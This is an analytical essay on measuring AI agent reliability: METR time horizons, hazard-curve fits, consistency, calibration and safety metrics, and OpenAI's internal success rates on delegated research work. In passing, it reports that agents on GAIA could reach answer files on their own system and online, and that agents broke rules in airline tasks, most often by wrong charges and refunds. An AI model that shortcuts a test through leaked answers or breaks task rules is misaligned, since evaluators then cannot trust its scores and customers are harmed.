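The scale λ sets how long the agent tends to last. The shape *k* determines how the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. The hazard rate stays constant if *k* is 1, rises if *k* is above 1, as with an ageing machine, and falls if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every model. Most were near 0.6, while people had a *k* of about 0.37. At 0.6, the hazard rate drops by 24% each time the length doubles, and at 0.37 it drops by 35%. Newer models had a longer λ than older ones but much the same *k*, so they fail less at every length, but the shape of their decline is no closer to that of people.

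A lower *k* isn't better or worse in itself, as the predictions for three workers with the same 50% horizon of one hour illustrate:

| | 1-minute task | 1-hour task | 10-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | 98.9% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Typical agent (*k* = 0.6) | 94% | 50% | 6% |
| People (*k* = 0.37) | 86% | 50% | 20% |

At this horizon, the person is the best of the three on long tasks and the worst on short ones. But the human curve pools people of different ability, which flattens it. Ord warned in 2025 that this kind of pooling can make the hazard rate appear to fall even if each individual's rate is constant.

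The estimates for individual models are also noisy. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a *k* closer to that of humans, because its 50% horizon was very long but its 80% horizon was ordinary. But its *k* was similar to that of other agents, which puzzled him.

### Why the hazard rate appears to fall

METR's data can't show whether an agent that has got through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second. They contain the result of each run but not when a failed run went wrong, so the hazard rate comes from comparing short tasks with other, longer tasks.

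A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent's hazard rate is constant within each kind of task, with a half-life of one hour on hard tasks and ten hours on easy ones. If tasks are split evenly between the two kinds, the agent will succeed on 72% of one-hour tasks. Compounding that rate over ten hours gives 4% for ten-hour tasks, but the true rate is 25%, because the agent still completes half of the easy ones. A single Weibull curve fitted to these results would show a falling hazard rate, even though the rate stays constant during every run.

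Real tasks do differ this much. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and measured how often all of a model's runs on a task ended the same way. If length alone determined the chance of success, about 60% of these sets of runs should have been unanimous, but 83% were. The gap is even larger in the GPT-5 figures from the first section. On tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, a literal half-life would give every run a 50% chance of success, so six runs would all agree only 3% of the time. GPT-5's runs all agreed on about two thirds of those tasks.

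So success falls with length largely because longer tasks more often contain something the agent can't do. Chance slips also matter, but they can't explain that much agreement. Agents behave more like Agent A from the first section than we would expect from the half-life.

The study by Khanal and colleagues gives some evidence of when runs go wrong. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, with three runs of each task on each of two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 runs. Each task had three to six graded subtasks, starting with the simplest. For GLM-4.5 Air, one of the stronger models, the share of runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. The model failed about a third of the very long tasks, so most of those failed runs ended before completing the easiest subtask. For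 DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2% to 11%, which was about half of its failures on very long tasks.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that errors are correlated, because an agent that starts on the wrong track tends to stay on it. That is plausible, but the figures would be the same if some long tasks were too hard for the agent from the first step. Either way, the figures don't fit an agent that works well for an hour and then makes a mistake.

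### Long for a person and short for an agent

Khanal and colleagues summarise each model by a reliability decay curve, which shows pass^k at each task length. They also measure partial credit, the weighted share of subtasks that a run completes. Averaged over the ten models on the standard scaffold, the results were:

| | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 to 120 minutes | 120 minutes or more |
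|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Partial credit, software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Partial credit, web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Partial credit, documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Task length had a large effect on success in software but almost none in document work. This is partly because the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes, mostly reading, may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task that takes a person just as long needs 15 to 25.

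The study's main claim is that reliability falls faster than compounding predicts. For example, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of long ones, while Khanal and colleagues predict 33% (0.758⁴) because they treat a long task as four short ones. But their short tasks take at most 5 minutes and their long ones at least 30, so a long task is at least six times as long. Compounding then predicts at most 19%, slightly less than Qwen3 30B achieved. DeepSeek V3 exceeded its prediction by much more. It succeeded on 79.8% of very long tasks, which were at least 24 times as long as the short ones, whereas compounding from its 92.9% on short tasks predicts at most 17%. Measured in human time, then, success fell more slowly than compounding predicts, which agrees with Hamilton's result.

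Some of the fall may come from a limit on input rather than from the models. The experimenters stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, which probably affected long tasks the most.

The study makes a good case against choosing an agent by its results on short tasks. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B had almost the same success rate on short tasks, 74.7% and 75.8%, but on very long tasks Llama succeeded 54.5% of the time and Qwen3 34.3%.

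The difficulty of METR's own tasks, which are mostly about software, follows human time more closely, but Nguyen and Fithian found an exception between 2 and 30 minutes. They replaced METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time with a single flexible curve for all the models. The curve was almost flat in that range, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for an AI model than a 2-minute one. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The flexible curve also predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than a straight line did, on all twelve measures they tried.

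The correction mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and barely changes the curves for the strongest models. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the same straight line should continue for tasks longer than those in the old suite, none of which exceeded 30 hours. If there were another stretch where difficulty barely rises with length, this time among tasks of several days, the horizon would jump with little gain in ability. If difficulty rose steeply there instead, real progress would barely raise the horizon. METR's longer tasks from November raise both possibilities for the newest horizons.

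### How far the figures depend on the method

In March 2026 METR tested how much its results depended on its own choices, mostly using Opus 4.6. One test dealt with failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Models occasionally fail even very easy tasks, but the logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so a few of them flatten the whole curve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on these tasks to successes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Its 50% horizon, the headline score, fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to about 9 hours, even though the changed results were strictly better.

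METR's estimates of the main uncertainties for recent models were:

| Change | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves | up to 35% lower | up to 100% higher |
| Correcting for errors in human times | about 30% lower, possibly 0% to 60% | about 20% higher, possibly 0% to 50% |
| Private tasks only (Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | lower for most recent models |

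Human task times contain considerable errors. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably rank there partly because those times are overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

The last row reflects only a handful of tasks. Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well on five public machine-learning tasks, and without the public tasks its horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any choice of curve, often a factor of two in either direction.

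A different correction raises the horizons. METR uses only the times of people who succeeded, although those who failed would presumably have needed longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, took the failures into account and got horizons 28% to 47% higher. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The growth rate is therefore much better established than any single horizon. However, METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

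### The dispute over the 99% horizon

The usual objection to METR's headline number is that it describes agents that fail half the time, and few people would hand over a job to such an agent. Ord thinks much useful work requires 99% reliability.

The formula gives a 99% horizon for any agent, but the result depends heavily on the choice of curve. For example, an agent might have a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour, which is close to METR's estimates for Opus 4.6. The logistic curve passes through both points if β is 0.56, and the Weibull curve does if *k* is 0.46. The constant-hazard curve has only one parameter, so it can match only one of the points, here the 50% point.

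| | Logistic | Weibull | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 24-hour task | 40% | 39% | 25% |
| 50% horizon | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% horizon | 1 hour | 1 hour | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 14 minutes | 12 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 11 seconds | 4 seconds | 10 minutes |

The constant-hazard curve's answer of 10 minutes sounds the most useful, but it shouldn't be trusted, because the curve is already wrong about the 80% horizon by a factor of nearly four. The other two curves agree closely for tasks between 24 hours and 15 minutes long, but below that they differ by a factor of three. The gap can be larger when each curve is fitted separately to METR's data. Ord gives an example where the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. The logistic curve fits slightly better overall, but Ord finds the Weibull slightly more plausible,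 so the choice between them remains open.

At 99.9% success, the logistic curve gives a horizon of less than a fifth of a second, and the Weibull gives less than a thirtieth of a second. No one can write a task that short. One of the alternatives METR tried in March caps success at 99.5% even on trivial tasks, on the grounds that people also slip up about once in 100 or 200 times. A curve with that cap never reaches 99.9%, so it has no 99.9% horizon.

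METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because, it says, measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones, which are hard to design and to time people on. It says the result would also be very sensitive to the choice of method and to broken tasks. For example, if one task in a hundred has a faulty grader, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%, and the horizon would measure the quality of the test instead of the agent.

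A 99% horizon read off the curve would also add little to the 50% horizon. In March, METR compared ways of fitting its data and found that giving every model the same slope produced the best predictions on unseen tasks. With a shared slope, the 99% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every agent, so it would rank them in the same order.

METR's remaining reason is that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. This is a reasonable guess about growth, but it doesn't establish how long those horizons are now. For the agent in the table, the 99% horizon would need about 12 doublings to reach 12 hours on the logistic curve and about 13 on the Weibull. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take roughly three and a half or four years, if the trend continues and the curves keep their shape. On the constant-hazard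 curve, it would take less than two years. Fast growth means the logistic and Weibull estimates differ by only a few months, but it doesn't help someone deciding today whether to let an agent work unattended on ten-minute tasks.

That person has little use for a horizon at any percentage. They could instead run the agent on many ten-minute tasks of the kind it will do. This would answer the question without assuming the shape of a curve, although confirming a 99% success rate takes hundreds of runs.

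## Consistency, robustness and predictability as separate measurements

Running an agent on hundreds of ten-minute tasks shows how often it succeeds under the test's conditions, but not whether it would do as well with differently worded requests or a tool that sometimes times out, or whether it could have identified its wrong results. Rabanser and colleagues measured these qualities separately from the success rate. The final version of their study, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

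Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can apply this definition to AI agents yet. An agent may reach the right result by breaking a rule, so it isn't clear what counts as a failure. The conditions aren't fixed either, because people give agents an open-ended mix of tasks in software that keeps changing. The study instead derives twelve metrics, which testers can compute today, from four concerns that recur in safety standards for aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and railways.

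### The twelve metrics

All the metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The last two columns give the scores of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026. The scores come from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA and the page *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs at a task all pass or all fail | 0.60 | 0.83 |
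| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same actions in the same proportions | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| | Resources | Whether runs use similar amounts of time and money | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | Faults | How well success holds up when tools fail | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Environment | How well it holds up when data formats change | 0.96 | 0.92 |
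| | Rewording | How well it holds up when instructions are phrased differently | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches how often the agent is right | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| | Discrimination | How well confidence separates successes from failures | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| | Brier score | How close confidence is to the outcome, run by run | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | How often the agent keeps to the rules | 0.99 | 0.94 |
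| | Harm | How mild its violations are when it breaks them | 0.50 | 0.40 |

GAIA consists of questions that an agent answers by searching the web, running code or reading files. Each has one short correct answer, and the study used 165 questions. Rabanser and colleagues used only the airline tasks from τ-bench, and kept 26 of the 50 because an audit had found errors in the other 24. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 62.8% of its GAIA runs and 79.5% of its τ-bench runs.

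### Outcome consistency

Every agent attempted every task five times. If *p* is the share of runs at a task that succeed, then:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

A task counts as 1 if the agent always or never solves it, and as 0 if the agent solves it exactly half the time. With many runs, Agent A from the first section would score 1.0, since each of its tasks always ends the same way. Agent B, which solves every task 80% of the time, would score 0.36. Agent C would score 0.60, because 60 of its 100 tasks count as 1 and the other 40 as 0. The metric equals 1 minus four times the variance between runs from the first section.

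Five-run scores overstate the consistency of an inconsistent agent, on average. An agent that solves a task half the time should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly. A three-two split scores 0.04, a four-one split 0.36 and a unanimous result 1, which average 0.2 when weighted by how often they happen. In general, if the true consistency is *C*, the average score from *K* runs is *C* + (1 − *C*)/*K*. With five runs, Agent B would therefore score about 0.49 and Agent C 0.68, while Agent A would still score 1.0. Multiplying a five-run score by five, subtracting 1 and dividing by four corrects the bias. This lowers GPT-5.5's score on GAIA from 0.60 to 0.50.

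A scaling error in the first version of the study was a worse problem. It gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results, according to the study's online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. A task with four successes in five runs scored 0; it now scores 0.36. The metric therefore measured the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. Four readers spotted the error independently. In their essay on the first version, Rabanser and colleagues gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. The corrected scores, averaged over the two benchmarks, range from 0.55 to 0.87, although the final version also added newer models and repaired the test software.

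Mixed results are common outside the study's two benchmarks too. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested a GPT-5-based agent that operates a computer through its screen. The agent solved about 78% of its tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten, so roughly two in five had mixed results.

### Robustness to rewording, faults and new formats

All three robustness metrics use the same ratio, capped at 1:

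robustness = success rate under changed conditions / normal success rate

An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The ratio compares only the totals, so it can miss sensitivity. If a new wording makes the agent fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, the agent still scores 1.0.

For the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. One question about the population of the French capital became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" Scores on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Most leading models were less affected by the rewording on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because a misread airline request still leads to one of a few possible actions, whereas a misread research question can start a completely different search.

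The environment test changed the format of the data but not its content. For example, the field "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and 14:00 became 2:00 PM. For the fault test, the software around the agent simulated time-outs, server errors and similar failures in 20% of tool calls. Twelve of the 15 agents scored at least 0.99 on this test in GAIA.

Agents can handle technical failures but stumble over a rephrased sentence, which Rabanser and colleagues find counterintuitive. But the fault test was milder than its 20% failure rate suggests. In the study's published pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The error therefore reaches the agent in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 2.1%, of calls, so an agent that makes 20 calls would see no error in about two thirds of its runs. The rewording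 test, by contrast, changed the instructions of every task.

In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, a 2026 working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, Raj, Krishna and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex scaffold with GPT-5-mini and the OpenHands scaffold with the Chinese model Kimi K2. When they rephrased instructions, translated them into another language and back, or added irrelevant text, the pass or fail results mostly stayed the same, with agreement between 0.75 and 0.90. Changing the environment lowered performance far more. On SWE-bench Verified, they moved each software problem's description from the instructions to a simulated issue tracker, where the agent had to look it up. Kimi K2's success rate dropped to 25%. On a test of calling software functions, they replaced the JSON data format with XML. Kimi K2 wrote XML with missing brackets and mismatched tags,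 and its success rate dropped to 0.1%, although it could make the same calls in JSON.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some of the changes that agents face in practice, such as a database moving or a tool switching to a new version. A robustness score near 1 is therefore hard to interpret without a description of what the testers changed.

### Comparing the paths that runs take

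Two runs can succeed by different routes. This matters to an auditor who has to check how an agent reached its result, or to a programmer who may have to undo it. Rabanser and colleagues compare each pair of runs in two ways. The first compares the proportions of each type of action, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The second compares the sequences of actions, using the edit distance, which is how many actions must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other. They divide this number by the length of the longer sequence.

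Averaged over both benchmarks, agents scored 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and 0.58 to 0.78 for their order. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when", meaning that agents reliably choose similar actions but vary the order. Part of the gap, though, comes from the scales. Suppose one run searches twice and then reads a page, while another searches once and then reads the page. Both runs search before reading, but their similarity is about 0.98 by mix and only 0.67 by order, because the extra search counts as a third of the longer sequence.

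Raj and colleagues put comparisons like these on a firmer statistical basis. Runs under the original instructions already differ from one another by chance, so a tester needs to know whether a change in wording makes them differ more. They collect several runs under each condition and calculate:

difference = similarity among original runs + similarity among changed runs − 2 × similarity between the two groups

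Each similarity is an average over pairs of runs. If the change has no effect, the result is zero on average, however erratic the agent is. A companion test for pass or fail results is less useful because its starting assumption is that the agent is perfectly consistent, which a single disagreement rules out.

The paths helped show how the agents failed. In the issue-tracker experiment, Kimi K2's runs had a similarity of 0.93 by mix of actions but only 0.55 by order, so it used much the same tools in a different sequence. In the XML experiment, both figures were about 0.6, because its whole approach had failed.

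Raj and colleagues also gave more weight to differences near the end of a run, since an agent may reasonably explore at the start but should have settled on a plan by the end. On database tasks with reordered columns, this weighting raised the similarity score for Codex's runs from 0.65 to 0.71 and lowered the score for OpenHands' runs from 0.43 to 0.38. Codex's runs differed mainly at the start, while OpenHands' runs still differed when the agent was putting together the final result. A developer could use this comparison to decide whether an agent needs a steadier plan at the start or a check at the end.

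These comparisons depend on what counts as an action. An agent that works through a terminal can type very different commands and still appear to repeat one action, "use terminal". *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) therefore separates the sequence of tools from the inputs the agent gives them, and hypothesizes that the sequence is much more stable than the inputs.

*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) used similarity between runs as a training reward and made agents more consistent, but it also points out that an agent can fail consistently. Without a separate reward for correct results, this training could turn occasional failures into permanent ones.

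### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

After each run, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence that it had succeeded, on a scale from 0 to 100. They chose this method because it is the only one available to ordinary users of commercial models, who can't inspect a model's internal calculations. Three metrics compare these ratings with the outcomes.

For calibration, the runs go into bins by stated confidence, for example all those between 80% and 90%:

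calibration = 1 − the average gap between confidence and success rate in each bin, weighted by the number of runs in it

For discrimination, testers form every possible pair of one successful and one failed run:

discrimination = the share of pairs in which the successful run has the higher confidence

Guessing gives 0.5, if ties count as half. The Brier score combines both qualities, with the outcome written as 1 for success and 0 for failure:

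Brier score = 1 − the average of (confidence − outcome)²

The usual Brier score is the average itself, where lower is better. The study subtracts it from 1 so that higher is better. An agent with an 80% success rate could get very different results depending on how it states its confidence:

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on every run | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
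| 80% on every run | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 90% on successes, 70% on failures | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 100% on successes, 0% on failures | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The agent in the second row is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a supervisor decide which results to check. The agent in the third row is much too confident on the tasks it fails, but a supervisor who checked every result with confidence below 80% would find all the failures.

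Real agents have become better calibrated. Their discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Averaged over the two benchmarks, calibration ranged from 0.36, for the least successful agent, to 0.93, while discrimination ranged only from 0.54 to 0.75. On τ-bench, every model was overconfident, and most models' confidence distinguished successful runs from failed ones no better than chance. On GAIA, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident.

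The most successful agent on GAIA got 79.2% of its runs right but scored only 0.57 on discrimination. Its Brier score was 0.80, barely above the 0.79 it would have scored by claiming complete certainty on every run. It would have scored higher, at 0.84, by reporting 79% confidence every time. GPT-5.5 also had a Brier score of 0.80, but this was better than the 0.77 it would have scored by always reporting its own average success rate.

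A tester can also look for signs of failure without asking the agent, by checking whether repeated runs agree. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 100 tasks. Agreement between the final answers predicted whether the majority answer was right with a discrimination of 0.62 to 0.78. Agreement on the second action predicted this less well, at 0.49 to 0.60, which is close to chance. Checking agreement this way took ten runs per task instead of one question to the agent.

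### Why safety stays out of the overall score

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score, with equal weights. The Brier score alone stands for predictability. They report safety separately:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

GPT-4o reads the record of each run, looks for broken rules and rates the worst violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1.0). GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its τ-bench tasks, with an average severity of 0.6, so its safety score was 0.96. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across all models.

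Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because a high score can hide severe harm. They give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. Its safety score would be 0.99, and averaging that with three other numbers would make the problem even harder to see. They therefore treat safety as a hard constraint, which good results elsewhere can't offset. But the safety score is itself an average, so an agent that commits a trivial violation in 4% of its tasks would also score 0.99.

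### Whether reliability really lags behind success

Rabanser and colleagues' main claim is that reliability has improved only slightly over 24 months while success rates have climbed. Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, success rates range from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. They also describe their dimensions of reliability as independent of capability.

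The definitions allow a weak agent to be reliable. An agent that failed every task and reported 0% confidence each time would have perfect outcome consistency and a perfect Brier score. But an agent that nearly always succeeds can't be very unreliable by these measures. If its success rate is *a*, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% and 0.96 at 99%. Its Brier score would equal *a* even if it reported 100% confidence on every run.

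In practice, reliability and success already rise together. The correlation between them across the 15 agents is 0.92, although ten extra percentage points of success go with only about 0.026 more reliability. The least successful agent and one of the most successful show where the difference comes from:

| Success rate | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
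| 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 79.0% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Robustness makes up a third of the overall score and was already near its maximum for the weakest agent, so the overall score could not have risen as fast as success. Predictability almost doubled, but a Brier score rises with success even if the agent's confidence is uninformative. The slow growth of the overall score is therefore weak evidence that reliability lags behind success.

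The consistency results allow a fairer test, because they show how much of an agent's variance comes from chance differences between runs. That share would be zero for Agent A and 100% for Agent B. For five agents on GAIA, after correcting for the small number of runs, it was:

| Success rate on GAIA | Outcome consistency | Lowest possible | Share of variance due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.55 | 45% |
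| 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.11 | 59% |
| 62.8% (GPT-5.5) | 0.60 | 0.07 | 54% |
| 68.5% | 0.84 | 0.14 | 23% |
| 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.34 | 30% |

The agents at the top and bottom of the table have the same outcome consistency, but much of the weakest agent's consistency comes from failing nearly every task. Among the four agents with success rates above 65%, chance accounts for 23% to 30% of the variance. Among the seven with success rates below 35%, that share averages 46%. The stronger agents on this benchmark were also less erratic, though GPT-5.5 was a clear exception.

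The evidence for a lag is better for discrimination, which high success rates don't automatically raise as they do the other two measures. On GAIA, discrimination averaged 0.68 among the four strongest agents and 0.73 among the seven weakest, so the agents that failed less often were no better at recognising their own failures. On τ-bench, however, Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination has generally improved in recent models.

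### Objections, limits and later work

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway, so nobody needs to measure reliability separately. They accept this for an agent that never fails, but current agents are far from that point, and developers keep writing harder tests. Agents that do sometimes fail can behave quite differently even when their success rates are similar. GPT-5.5 and the agent with a 68.5% success rate are less than six points apart on GAIA, but chance accounts for more than twice as large a share of GPT-5.5's variance. This reply is convincing, and it doesn't depend on the claim that reliability lags behind capability.

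The other objection is that people don't always want more of each quality. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be perfectly consistent but useless. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can leave out or reweight any metric that doesn't suit their purpose. That is sensible, but the overall score then means different things for different uses.

In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues add that reliability may still be improving quickly, even though it is improving more slowly than success rates. A straight line through their early results would reach 100% reliability in about three years. They doubt that progress will be linear, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

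The study has other limits, most of them listed in the paper. It uses two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. An AI model judges safety, and its errors affect the score. The experimenters set the temperature to 0 where models allowed it, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the setting that gives the best results. In the 60,000 coding runs described in the first section, however, a temperature of 0 did not reduce the spread. According to the dashboard, agents on GAIA could also find the answers in a file on their own system and in copies online. The final version blocked these routes.

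An open review of the first version on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on new papers, includes a request for guidance on choosing weights for different uses. It also raises the concern that some metrics may be so closely related that the score counts the same quality twice. The strong correlation with success suggests this concern is fair, since outcome consistency and the Brier score both partly measure how often an agent succeeds.

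No one appears to have repeated the whole study independently. The closest follow-up is *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which applies four of the metrics (outcome and resource consistency, calibration and discrimination) to five agents built on OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It uses CORE-Bench, where success rates had become too high to distinguish the agents, and argues that such a benchmark is still useful for measuring reliability. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) keeps the four dimensions and adds two for agents that act on the outside world or retain memories: whether they can recover from a failure, and whether people can keep them under control.

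*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts many of the same measures but rejects a combined score. Instead, testers set a minimum for each measure before the runs begin. An agent whose confidence is unrelated to whether it is right would fail even if it handled time-outs perfectly, whereas in an average the perfect score could make up for that weakness.

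## Success rates on real work compared with benchmarks

Every success rate in the earlier sections comes from tasks that a test designer prepared, with fixed inputs and clear pass-or-fail grading. People rarely prepare their own work that carefully before giving it to an agent. They leave things out of the request, change their minds halfway through, and may not learn for weeks whether the result was any good. A benchmark score is at best a forecast of how often an agent will succeed at such work, and until 2026 little published data existed to test that forecast.

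### OpenAI's figures for delegated research

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how the company's own researchers use coding agents. OpenAI estimated how often agents finished the tasks these researchers gave them without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

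| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended on the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the other 75% of serving tasks as failures, but some may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in. In an earlier report with the same main title, published in September, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one such intervention.

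The September report also explains the method, which OpenAI has since updated. An AI agent, rather than a grader written for each task, classified the outcomes of researchers' sessions. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate, rather than a measurement, of how long a person would have taken, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

That exclusion could greatly affect the success rate. If a third of the tasks had uncertain outcomes and 46% of the rest succeeded, the overall rate could be anywhere from 31% to 64%. Uncertain outcomes are probably most common in work where nobody has defined success beforehand, which benchmarks also leave out.

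OpenAI's time estimates also aren't quite comparable with METR's. METR times people who are new to a task. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a task that OpenAI estimates at three hours may take longer by METR's measure.

### What researchers choose to delegate

The agents did not necessarily become twice as good between March and October. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, and such a change can have a large effect. If agents did only the two kinds of work above, and always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of the others, increasing monitoring from a fifth of the tasks to half would raise the overall rate from 36% to 52%. OpenAI did see a notable increase in the use of agents to monitor runs between January and August.

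Success rates can also fall because researchers who see an agent succeed may give it a harder task next time. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks. An agent's overall success rate could therefore stay the same even if it improved at every kind of work. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this, since one three-hour task can be much harder than another.

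A benchmark avoids this problem because its tasks stay the same. A company could combine the two approaches by saving a sample of the tasks its staff delegated in March, with the files as they were then, and giving the same sample to the agents it uses in October.

For similar reasons, the 46% may not carry over to other workplaces. OpenAI's researchers use agents all day and presumably know which tasks to keep for themselves. Someone with less experience might choose less suitable tasks to delegate and see a lower rate.

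The unaided success rate also doesn't measure how useful an agent is. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The respondents can steer the agents and discard bad results. In interviews, however, researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop".

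### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

To estimate how far these rates fall below what benchmarks would predict, the technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% time horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed four times in five. The internal horizons come from OpenAI's November report and the model card released with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. For the benchmark horizons, Naam converts ECI, an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, into an estimated METR horizon. A second comparison uses *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress.

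| Source of the 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's |
|---|---|---|
| ECI estimate for the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI estimate for the frontier on September 1 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the ratios in the last row gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

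OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. If we place the tasks in the middle of each band, at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw METR's logistic curve through the two rates, we get:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon is far outside the two bands, and changing October's 35% by one percentage point in either direction moves the horizon to 13 or 20 minutes. Still, the horizon is close to Naam's figure.

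Naam also argues that the internal horizon is growing far more slowly than forecast, but this claim depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success rate. In the rough check, the 80% horizon barely moved in seven months, which supports the claim. The 50% horizon grew 2.6 times over the same period, doubling about every five months, which is only somewhat slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's tasks.

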